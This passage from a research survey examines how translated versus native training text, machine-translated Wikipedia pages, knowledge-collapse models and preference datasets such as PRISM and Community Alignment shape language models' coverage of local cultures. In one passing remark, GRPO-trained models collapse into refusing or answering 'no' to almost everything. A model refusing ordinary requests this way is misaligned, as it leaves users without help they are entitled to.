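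The team tested local knowledge in Norwegian with four models that differed only in their Norwegian training text. Two were trained on web pages and two on translations. The web-trained models did better throughout training on a test of Norwegian idioms and on quiz questions from the national broadcaster. The same happened in Nynorsk, the less common of Norway's two written standards. Late in training, the models trained on translations did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests of common sense and science. The translations came from more strictly filtered pages, so the difference in source quality can't explain why the models trained on them did worse on local questions.

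Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, compared native and translated text in Indonesian and Tamil, and also trained models on translations first and then on native text. The table shows accuracy for their largest models (774 million parameters). In the inference test, models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The toxicity test was only in Indonesian.

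| Language | Pretraining text, in tokens | Grammar | Sentiment | Inference | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.3 billion native | 57.4 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 |
| Indonesian | 2.9 billion translated | 49.7 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 |
| Indonesian | 2.9 billion translated, then 1.0 billion native | 54.5 | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 |
| Tamil | 5.0 billion native | 70.9 | 86.2 | 43.4 | – |
| Tamil | 4.8 billion translated | 62.8 | 90.6 | 43.6 | – |
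| Tamil | 4.8 billion translated, then 2.5 billion native | 72.8 | 92.1 | 45.6 | – |

Models trained on translated text did well on sentiment and inference but poorly on toxicity and grammar. Guessing scores 50 on the grammar test. Recognising an insult in Indonesian requires knowing what Indonesians find insulting, which translated English pages rarely cover. Adding native Indonesian text to the training data recovered about a third of the loss on toxicity.

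The Tamil sentiment scores are odd because the translation system was very poor at Tamil. It scored 4.6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. Before the sentiment test, all the models trained on example reviews machine-translated from English. Models that had already trained on a lot of machine-translated Tamil may have learned more easily from these examples.

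Training on translated text and then on native text is still a sensible plan for a language with little text. In Tamil, models trained this way predicted native text better than models trained on twice as much native text alone, although the training on both kinds of text was also longer overall. Simplifying the English before translating it made the models worse at predicting native text.

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, reversed the direction and trained small models on English that had been machine-translated from 24 languages. This is close to a best case, because machines translate into English better than into most small languages. With a gigabyte of training text each, the model trained on translations from Swedish scored 74.4% on grammar, and one trained on native English scored 75.4%. On English web pages, the Swedish-derived model had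 a perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) of 21.0, compared with 15.3 for the native model. The native model had trained on pages from the same web collection, which exaggerates this gap, but no model trained on translations matched it on other text either.

Translating text into English could also add local knowledge to the training data. A Swahili page about farming in Kenya, translated into English, adds information that an English page translated into Swahili does not. Kunz did not test the models for such knowledge, and the method works only for knowledge that someone has already written down.

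Questions from local sources expose gaps that translated tests can hide. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports that scores on locally sourced and translated questions in one benchmark differed by more than 20 points for some models in some languages. *MSQA* (2026), which describes a test of short factual questions from local sources, recommends training on local text instead of translations. It reports that CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model, got 13.1% right, compared with 3.6% for Qwen3, a general multilingual model of the same size. The two models come from different developers and differ in many other ways, so the comparison only weakly supports that recommendation.

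### Updesh and instruction data from Wikipedia

Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built *UPDESH*, a dataset of 9.5 million training examples in 13 Indian languages and English. About three-quarters are reasoning exercises that a large model translated from English. Another large model generated the rest from Wikipedia pages in each language, by writing questions about the pages and answering them. Some of these are based on 26,800 items about Indian culture, such as festivals, food and religious practices.

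The researchers trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, on each part separately and on both together. The understanding tests are multiple-choice questions. The writing tests are translation and summarisation, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the output matches a reference text. For the last column, seven versions of Phi-4 answered questions that Indian users might ask, and GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs. The figure is the share of comparisons each version won.

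| Instruction data | Llama, understanding | Llama, writing | Phi-4, understanding | Phi-4, writing | Phi-4, cultural questions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 12.7 | 56.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Translated reasoning | 41.5 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 1.8 | 46% |
| Generated from Wikipedia | 48.5 | 19.7 | 59.2 | 32.0 | 52% |
| Both | 44.0 | 32.3 | 59.2 | 32.7 | 62% |

Chitale and colleagues conclude that generating training text from local pages is better than translating. The writing scores are weak evidence for this, because the Wikipedia part includes translation and summarisation exercises and the reasoning part does not. Phi-4 scored 28.6 without any of this training, so its score of 1.8 probably means that the model no longer answered in the expected form.

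The cultural comparison is more relevant, but its result depends on the scoring method. Chitale and colleagues ranked the models by Elo, a chess rating that changes after each game and so depends on the order of play. The translated data scored higher on Elo, 1537 to 1483. The win rates favour the Wikipedia data and are probably more reliable here, because every model faced the others about equally often.

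GPT-4o's reliability as a judge is also doubtful. When it rated samples of the training data, it agreed with native speakers on only 45% to 60% of ratings for qualities such as fluency. A model can win comparisons judged by GPT-4o by giving longer or more confident answers, as well as by knowing more about India. A more direct test of that knowledge would be to ask each model about facts in the Wikipedia pages used to generate the examples.

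Wikipedia also limits what the examples can contain. Chitale and colleagues acknowledge that it may document urban practices better than those of rural or minority communities. When translating English into Assamese, the model often produced Bengali, which uses the same script, and a filter had to remove the results.

### Drafts that speakers correct

The best evidence on corrected drafts comes from Wikipedia, which in January 2019 added Google Translate to a tool that gives volunteers a machine-translated draft of an article to edit. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) uses differences in when and where the service became available to estimate its effect on more than 100 language editions. The number of translated articles rose by 139%, with no loss of quality. Editors also used the tool to fill gaps they cared about, translating biographies of women at twice the rate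 that existing articles would predict.

But the share of translations made from English rose from 68% to 81%, so volunteers were producing more articles in their own languages with more of the content coming from English. The largest editions gained over ten times as much as the smallest, and there was little effect in sub-Saharan Africa. Small editions have few editors, and a draft is of limited use if none of them has time to correct it.

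### How translation errors return in the next crawl

MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes the effects of publishing machine-translated drafts without correcting them. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, more than two-thirds of the longer pages contained some machine translation. After taking over the Greenlandic edition, Kenneth Wehr first deleted almost everything in it. The editions in the article are probably worse than average, because problems draw attention to them.

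The wider web has the same problem. Kunz cites research by Thompson and colleagues (2024) showing that a large share of web text is machine-translated, especially in languages with little data. A better-known estimate, from the analytics firm Graphite, covers AI-written articles rather than machine translation. Live in the Future's *52% of English Web Content Is AI-Generated* reports Graphite's estimate that AI wrote 51.7% of sampled English articles by May 2025, compared with 2.2% in January 2020. Very little AI-written text existed in early 2020, so much of the 2.2% may be human writing that the detector mislabelled.

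A translation error can spread through training data. For example, a translation program might pick the wrong Inuktitut word for a tool, and a volunteer who can't read Inuktitut might publish the page. A crawler then saves the page, and language-identification software correctly labels it as Inuktitut but doesn't check whether the words make sense. When developers train the next translation program on the page, the wrong word becomes more likely in the next batch of articles. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes how uncorrected pages of this kind become training data.

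A small number of machine-translated pages can make up most of the text available in a small language. The smallest languages in the AfirkaLLM collection average about a book's worth of text each. One volunteer could match that with 200 machine-translated articles of 540 tokens. Open releases of translated text create the same risk on a larger scale. If a future corpus combined all the Maltese text in MultiSynt/MT and HPLT 3.0, less than 1% of the tokens would come from ordinary web pages. Idahl and colleagues warn about this risk and label their corpus as synthetic, but the label may be lost when someone copies the text to another site.

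Better filtering of existing pages is an alternative to generating new ones. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) used language models to rate web pages in 35 languages, then trained lightweight classifiers on the ratings. A model can often judge text in a language that it can't write well. But these classifiers score pages for educational value, so a developer who wanted to keep recipes or farmers' forum posts would have to train them on a different standard.

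### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks what would happen to human knowledge if people came to rely on AI for most of it. Peterson simulates 25 people trying to learn the truth about a subject and represents that truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge near the middle and rare knowledge in the tails.

In each round, a person can pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample, or do nothing. In the main version, AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean, which excludes more than 40% of the distribution. The most recent 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, and they use past earnings to judge which kind of sample is worth buying. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives,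 assumes that public knowledge covers the full range, and searches only within that narrower range.

Peterson measures the gap between the public curve *p* and the true curve *q* with the Hellinger distance:

*H* = √(½ ∫ (√*p* − √*q*)² d*x*)

The distance is 0 when the curves are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. After nine generations, it was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. The last distance is about 4.4 times the first, although the paper gives 3.2 times.

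Without new generations, people still lost some rare knowledge, but the loss did not keep growing. The effect was very small when AI samples covered two standard deviations. People who quickly learned the value of full samples could offset a moderate discount.

Peterson chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. The fixed cut-off is the most doubtful assumption, given the rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues found, although they measured what models write, not what people read and remember. The simulation may also be too optimistic, because anyone who pays can sample the whole truth in any round, whereas in reality a remedy is lost when the last healer who knows it dies.

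Narrow answers can also spread through text that people write themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who gets a list of the best films from ChatGPT and then writes an article based on it without further help. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe how shared knowledge could collapse even if AI gave accurate answers. In their model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows. Good AI advice about their own situation gives them less reason to make the effort, so shared knowledge can decline. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of this model, objects that the result depends on how much people would reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. The critique does cite partial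 evidence, including a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

### Whether several models slow the collapse

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a related problem with real but very small models. They randomly divided English Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a pretrained model and trained each copy on its share. The models then wrote continuations of passages from the text. The researchers pooled and shuffled these continuations, divided them among the models as training text for the next round, and repeated this for ten rounds. They measured each model's perplexity on original Wikipedia text.

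The single model did best at first, because it was trained on all the text, but it soon got much worse. Averaged over ten rounds, a group of four did best. The group of 16 started badly and improved. With larger models, of about 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, a group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round reduced the differences without removing them.

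Each model in a larger group also trained on less generated text, which helps once that text has become bad. Hodel and West accept that this explains part of the effect, but their further tests suggest that it can't explain all of it. They propose subsidies for specialised models that use less common training data and serve minority communities.

The experiment gives only indirect support for that proposal. The models differed in which random passages of English they had seen, so the results can't show whether a Māori model would preserve knowledge that an English one loses. Average perplexity, like average loss, hardly changes when a model loses a rare fact. Many regional models are also trained on machine-translated English, so a group of them could contain much the same facts.

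In the main experiment, generated text replaced all the original text after the first round, whereas on the web older human writing mostly stays available. Models' answers became more diverse during the years when AI-written text spread across the web. If training on AI-written text was already narrowing models, other changes in how developers built them outweighed the effect. That is reassuring about large models answering in English, but it is not evidence about Inuktitut, which has much less human text to dilute errors in generated text.

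### Which excluded knowledge generated text can add

Generated text can help most with knowledge that someone has already written down in another language or form. For example, many English pages explain how vaccines work, and translation can supply that information for questions asked in Tamil. When a fact appears on only one local page, a developer could generate many questions and explanations from the page instead of repeating the page 20 times. That might make the fact easier for a model to recall in new wording, although the Updesh tests did not measure this.

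Training a model on text it wrote from memory can help it use in one language what it learned in another. Knowledge can fail to transfer fully into English as well as from it. For example, Gemini explained Igbo culture better in Igbo than in English.

None of these methods would recover the Ticuna bark remedy if healers were the only people who knew it. A model writing about the tree could repeat what botanists have published or invent a use, and translating the text into Ticuna would make an invented use look like local knowledge. A Ticuna speaker correcting the draft could add the real remedy if the community wanted it published, but the knowledge would come from the speaker, and the draft would only reduce the amount of typing.

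## Studies of who gives feedback and what they can choose between

A speaker who corrects a machine's draft can add the bark remedy, but someone who rates answers for preference data usually can't, because raters choose among answers that models have already written. What a model learns from those choices depends on who makes them and on the candidate set (the answers a rater is shown).

### From choices to scores

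Developers often turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each answer has a score *r*, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If 75% of people choose A over B, A's score is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than B's. If 75% also choose B over C, A's score is about 2.2 higher than C's. The formula then predicts that 90% of people would choose A over C, even if nobody has compared them.

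Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose that a fourth answer, D, describes the bark remedy and that no rater sees it. Then *r*(D) does not appear in the calculation, and a score of −5 fits the data as well as 5. A reward model computes scores from an answer's words, so it would still give D a score, but only by extrapolating from similar answers.

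DPO has the same limit. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Value Drifts* that it replaces the score with β ln(*p* / *p*₀), plus a term that cancels out when two answers to the same question are compared. Here *p* is the probability the model now gives the answer, *p*₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The calculation includes only answers that raters saw, so no rater's choice can favour D, though D may become more or less likely as a side effect.

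The formula also depends only on gaps between scores, so a choice between two terrible answers affects training as much as a choice between two excellent ones. If a healer reads four wrong accounts of the bark and picks the least wrong, training makes that wrong account more likely relative to the other three.

### PRISM

Outsiders seldom know who rates answers for commercial models. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis that found makers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. The PRISM dataset links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

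In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first filled in a survey about their backgrounds and values. They wrote instructions for how a model should behave and used sliders to show how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy.

Each participant then held six conversations with models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four of 21 models each replied to the opening message in 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The slider let participants rate every reply as poor, which they couldn't have done by simply choosing one. The conversation continued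 with the top-rated model, which gave two replies at each turn.

Most participants wanted models to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether a model should reflect their values, which received an average rating of 54 with a wide spread.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people were noisy. The rankings also depended on the subject, and some models did well on controversial questions but poorly on ordinary ones.

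Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Panels of 10 or 20 people were more likely than larger ones to pick a model that others rated poorly. A panel of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the US population as a whole than a representative panel did, but worse for people who were not white. Even the most popular model in the US was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others picked at random, though chance alone would give 25%.

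PRISM over-represents the UK and the US because the team wanted samples that matched the census in both countries. This required at least 300 people from each, together two-fifths of all participants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that the whole sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated. Participants also needed English. They could ask about a local practice, but the answers came from the same 21 models, and someone who knew a better answer could mention it only in written feedback at the end.

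### A survey of 15,000 people

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Meta, tested whether models offer the range of answers that people want. They used the two axes of the World Values Survey map described earlier. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

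The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and each person saw 20 of them. Every prompt came with four answers, one of which was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers instructed the same model to write the other three, and selected one for each end of a value axis and one in between. About 70% of the prompts used the two axes above, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

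A secular or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's score on an axis was the average score of the answers they chose. The team then gave the prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge where each reply fell compared with the balanced answer. GPT-4o had matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time.

In English, almost every model scored on the secular side of one axis and the self-expression side of the other. People's scores were spread around the middle in all five countries. The models' scores matched only 41% of people's scores.

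The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two axes, not the share of the models' answers that people would like. The researchers left out every choice of the default Llama answer, which people picked 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The default answers mostly expressed secular or self-expression values, so including them would probably raise the 41%. Their popularity suggests that many people, especially Americans, were happy with what a model normally says, although they may have liked the writing more than the values.

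People's scores may also look more varied than their preferences are. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two axes, each person saw about seven per axis. After the default choices were removed, a typical American's score on an axis was based on about three answers. If people had picked those three at random, 37% would have scored on the traditional side and 37% on the secular side. Each model's score was based on about 21 prompts per axis, so chance affected it much less. The survey therefore can't establish how much individuals differ, but it shows that many people choose traditional answers when they have the option.

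The two axes did not separate the five countries on these everyday prompts. The original World Values Survey questions, about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride, do separate countries. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues relied on this separation when they compared Indic models with Indian opinion. Replies to a request for a wedding toast may bring out different preferences than those questions do. Recruiting raters from more countries would also not be enough if the answers they see are all alike.

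In French, Italian and Portuguese, models leaned the same way as in English, but less strongly. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional and survival values. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's introduction to a paper on Wikipedia focused on inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but on Wikipedia being free and saving time in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could find some of the missing variety by generating answers in Hindi and translating them, but they did not test this.

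### Asking for varied answers

Developers usually build a candidate set by asking a model the same question several times and relying on chance to vary the answers. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival answer, on average across the models. If every answer were equally likely to be traditional, the probability would be about 4% per answer, and a rater would have to read 23 answers for a 60% chance of finding one. Raising the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words did not reliably help.

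The researchers then asked a model to write all four answers at once, and to make them represent diverse values. The shares rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers, although the researchers named neither in the instruction. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

The effect is easy to see in GPT-4o's replies to someone who is procrastinating and wants to chat. Four ordinary replies all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the person's mind. One reply in the varied set proposed spending five minutes on the task, and another said that slowing down to talk is valuable in itself.

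Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about different values but express only some of them by default. Asking for variety can bring out the others, but it would not supply knowledge a model never learned. In the bark example, four varied answers might recommend a doctor, prayer, rest and a herbal tea without mentioning the remedy.

### Effects on training

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether training could move a model towards a chosen value. They made three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. One had four ordinary answers from Llama 3.3 70B, one had four varied answers from the same model, and one had PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. GPT-4o rated the answers and always preferred the one closest to the target value.

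They compared four methods. The simplest was to put ten examples of preferred answers in the model's prompt. The second was supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce preferred answers. The third added DPO after supervised training, and the fourth added GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and GPT-4o scores them. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the adapted Llama 3.1 8B closer to the target value than the original model was, so 50% means no change.

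| Method | Traditional: ordinary, 1 model | Traditional: ordinary, 21 models | Traditional: varied, 1 model | Survival: ordinary, 1 model | Survival: ordinary, 21 models | Survival: varied, 1 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 49% | 51% | 53% | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Supervised training | 50% | 56% | 70% | 47% | 61% | 74% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% | 51% | 62% | 81% |
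| Supervised, then GRPO | 51% | 58% | 83% | 49% | 65% | 80% |

Training on ordinary answers from one model achieved almost nothing. When none of the four answers is traditional, GPT-4o's preference is close to arbitrary, so the model has nothing consistent to learn. Answers from 21 models helped a little. Varied answers from a single model helped much more with every training method, but not when the model only saw examples in its prompt. In that case, PRISM's original answers did better for survival values.

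Ordinary answers were not always useless. For self-expression, which models already favour, DPO reached 68% with ordinary answers and 96% with varied ones.

The GRPO results need some care because the training settings sometimes differed between versions. With ordinary answers, models sometimes collapsed into refusing or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers raised the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For survival values, the penalty was four times as high with ordinary answers as with varied ones, which would limit how much the ordinary version changed in training. For traditional values, though, the two versions that used one model had equal penalties, and the gap was just as large.

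GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results, with no human raters, so a model could win by learning GPT-4o's idea of a traditional answer. Zhang and colleagues reply that the experiment still tests whether a rater's preference can be learned from a given set of candidates, and the design is sound for that purpose. But a model that mentioned God and grandparents in every reply might also win, and people with traditional values might find it patronising. Zhang and colleagues say that their evidence for varied answers is weaker than their evidence against ordinary ones, because they tested only these two axes.

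Bhatia and colleagues found a similar problem in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used preference datasets. The preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance on subjects such as immigration and differed in length, tone or style. Training on UltraFeedback usually changed a model's stances little, although one method raised the average probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. When the researchers created pairs of answers with opposite stances, DPO changed the model's stances much more, but reinforcement learning with a reward model still hardly changed them. The training method therefore matters as well as the answers being compared.

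### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons when counted the same way. About 66% of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in a language other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. The typical annotator held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

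Annotators rated answers to ready-made prompts and then wrote their own prompts. They saw three varied answers and one default answer in the first turn, and four varied answers in later turns. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where they disagree. Xu and colleagues cite research that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two other preference datasets, with less than a quarter of it due to plain error. Most public datasets keep only one label per example, so developers can't use them to decide how to combine conflicting preferences.

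Llama 3.3 70B wrote every answer in the dataset, so annotators could choose only among answers it was able to produce. It also drafted the ready-made prompts, under instructions to avoid physical health, politics and several other subjects. A question about a medicinal plant could therefore enter the dataset only if an annotator thought to ask it.

All five languages have many speakers, and only Hindi is under-represented online. Indian annotators worked in Hindi or English, although 26% of them were Dravidian, a group whose languages include Tamil and Telugu. All annotators received instructions in English, and the recruiting company screened out people who knew no English.

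Zhang and colleagues tried to match the population that uses AI in each country and reported where they fell short. In India, 69% of annotators were men, 74% were under 35, and about 82% had completed post-secondary education. People over 55 struggled with the software so much that staff had to help them by video call, and they made up only 4% of the Indian group. The team also released subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but these don't correct for education.

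Only about two of the 703 Brazilian annotators (0.3%) were Indigenous. Even if both spoke Ticuna, which is unlikely, their choices would have almost no effect among those of the other 701. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that post-training can also exaggerate such an imbalance, making a model lean more strongly towards the majority's opinions than the data does.

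### What raters can recognise

Raters need no special knowledge to say whether they prefer a secular or a traditional answer. But an account of a remedy, a ritual or a proverb can be wrong, and rating such accounts well requires that at least one candidate is accurate and that the rater can recognize it.

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) measured how often locals can do this. The researchers collected 3,490 questions connected with Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and had native speakers rate answers from nine models. They also asked native speakers whether they knew the right answer without looking it up. The table shows the share of questions for which they said yes.

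| Culture | Specific cultural items | Opinions about such items | Social norms | Everyday common sense | Proverbs, slang and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50% | 53% | 96% | 100% | 56% |
| Arab | 70% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Japanese | 17% | 87% | 87% | 93% | 23% |

Almost any local can judge an answer about manners, but Japanese speakers knew the answer to only 17% of questions about specific cultural items, and Arabic speakers to only 20% of those about language and proverbs. The true figures may be lower, since people sometimes think they know an answer when they don't. Raters who don't know the answer can look online, but they won't find knowledge that nobody has published. If they can't check, they are likely to choose the most fluent or confident response.

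High agreement between raters does not rule this out, because two people who have never heard of a ritual can both prefer the same plausible but made-up answer. Guo and colleagues found such agreement when they had a second group rate a sample of the answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92).

Preference training also seems to add much less knowledge than further pretraining. Guo and colleagues trained models on their ratings with DPO and had GPT-4o score the results out of 10. On Japanese questions, DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 2.63 to 3.11. A version of the same model with extra pretraining and instruction training in Japanese scored 5.69, and DPO raised that to 6.01. For Gemma 2 9B, the Japanese training added 1.42 points and DPO then added 0.10.

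Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps models that already have fairly good knowledge of a culture and does little for those that don't. Consistent with this, Mistral 7B, the weakest of the four models they tested, barely improved in Chinese or Japanese, and its score on specific Chinese items fell from 3.03 to 2.43. But Llama 3.1 8B, the second weakest, gained more than the two stronger models in all three cultures. It may have learned more about these cultures than its answers normally showed, in which case preference training could bring out that knowledge.

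Native speakers can also check answers that a machine has written from outside sources. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) built ArabPref from descriptions of customs in 22 Arab League countries, which they collected from travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing English collection. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turned these descriptions into pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviour. Forty annotators, 95% of them living in their native countries, then checked the test items and rejected 15.25% of the English candidates.

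The annotators could remove a false custom, but they could not vote for a custom that no English-language source had mentioned. The checks described cover the test items but not the training pairs. If the training pairs had the same share of faults as the test items, about 2,400 of the 15,530 English pairs would be faulty.

Training on ArabPref with DPO raised Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, from 3.40 to 4.24 out of 5 for cultural appropriateness in Arabic, according to a model acting as judge. Its score for general quality rose slightly more, from 3.57 to 4.49. Much of the gain in cultural appropriateness may therefore come from better answers overall.

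### Elders and practitioners as raters

Someone with specialist knowledge could recognise an answer that most locals would miss. In general medicine, doctors did this for *MedGo* (2024), a Chinese medical model. They marked about 10,000 answers to common clinical questions as acceptable or unacceptable, and the developers used the marks for DPO.

A limited search of preprints found no comparable study in which elders, healers or other holders of a tradition rated answers for training. Models for traditional medicine have used other methods. *Enhancing the Traditional Chinese Medicine Capabilities of Large Language Model* (2024) describes ranking answers automatically, partly by how closely they resembled a reference answer, before DPO. In *AyurParam*, Gorugantu, Nauman and colleagues (2025) trained a model on expert-curated questions and answers about Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system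 of medicine. Curated answers can add facts that no model would have produced, so they may be more useful than ratings for missing knowledge.

Experts in a tradition have judged finished models. Two men assessed the accuracy of *Mod-Guide* (2026), a system that explains why a post might offend minorities in Bangladesh. One held a qualification in Hindu beliefs and scriptures, and the other had represented Indigenous young people at international meetings on their rights. The Hindu expert found most answers somewhat correct, but considered GPT-4's own answers shallow compared with those that drew on material from the community. Two people cannot speak for every Hindu or Indigenous person in the country, and their judgments did not become training data.

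Community organisations can also decide what raters should look for. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a study of health chatbots in which civil society organisations helped set the four criteria that non-expert raters used. The organisations reported that community health workers tended to want short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer, more reassuring ones. The researchers who checked passages for Azin and colleagues wanted explicit recognition of how much an Indigenous community had contributed to each source, a criterion that a general rater might never consider.

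However, criteria can't replace knowledge. A non-expert can judge whether an answer about a kola nut is clear and respectful without knowing what a nut with five parts means to an Igbo family. That is one reason Uzor and colleagues argue that cultural tests should start from community knowledge and use human judges.

Developers could let experts write an answer when every candidate is wrong. In a small preliminary study by Zhang and colleagues, about 200 people in each country could similarly describe the reply they would have preferred. A healer's written answer could then be added to the candidates, and other people who know the plant could compare it with the models' answers. Developers should also include an option to reject all the candidates, so that the least wrong one does not count as a success.

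Experts may also want a model to withhold information, such as the bark recipe in the invented Ticuna case. A Ticuna rater could express that preference if one candidate answer named the plant but referred the reader to a healer. General raters might rate that answer poorly, since Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered an answer's rating in PRISM. On such questions, a few raters from the community would be a better guide than thousands of people who just want an answer.

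## Experiments that train models on the values of particular populations

Recruiting raters from a small community may change nothing, because standard training pools everyone's choices. Researchers have tried several ways to preserve a minority's preferences, including separate models, personalised training and written rules.

### How a pool hides a minority

Suppose 90% of raters choose answer A over answer B 95% of the time, while the other 10% choose A 10% of the time. Across the pool, A wins 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 86.5% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a score for A that is 1.86 higher than B's. If only the larger group had rated the answers, the gap would have been 2.94. A still scores higher, so a model trained to maximise the score gives everyone A, including the people who reject it 90% of the time. The smaller group would have to make up 53% of the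 raters before B scored higher.

Because training usually penalizes moving away from the starting model, the trained model may still give answer B. In theory, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives B 13.5% of the time with the minority in the pool and 5% without them. If β is 0.1, it almost never gives B in either case. The minority's effect therefore depends on β, which developers may choose for other reasons.

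Pooling does not always favour the majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that, under certain conditions, pooled scores rank answers by their Borda score, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another one. Suppose 55% of raters rank the answers A, C, B and 45% rank them C, B, A. A is preferred to each other answer by 55% of raters. C is preferred to A by 45% and to B by all of them, an average of 72.5%, so C wins although most raters prefer A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats such results as a fault, but a minority may welcome the compromise. The result also depends on which answers are compared, because A would win without B.

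*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of pooling the preferences of two groups that disagreed in a single reward model, with GPT-4 playing the raters. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8%, slightly worse than chance, when the first group was twice as large, and to 42.0% when it was ten times as large. Between equal groups and the ten-to-one mix, accuracy for the first group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%. A developer could easily miss the problem, because overall accuracy on a test set with the same ten-to-one mix would be 69%, about the same as with equal groups.

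### Alternatives to a single pool

A developer can train a separate model for each population, or a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a shared model). Each model or adapter needs its own data, and someone has to decide which one a user gets. Telling a single model which community the user belongs to takes far fewer resources, but it works only if the model has already learned what people in that community value, and it may lead to stereotyped answers.

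*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a compromise called low-rank reward modelling. The model learns a few shared scoring functions and gives each rater weights for them. If one function rewards frankness and another caution, a rater might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. This method needs less data per person than separate models, but it cannot represent a preference that isn't a combination of the shared functions, such as a rule about who may learn a recipe.

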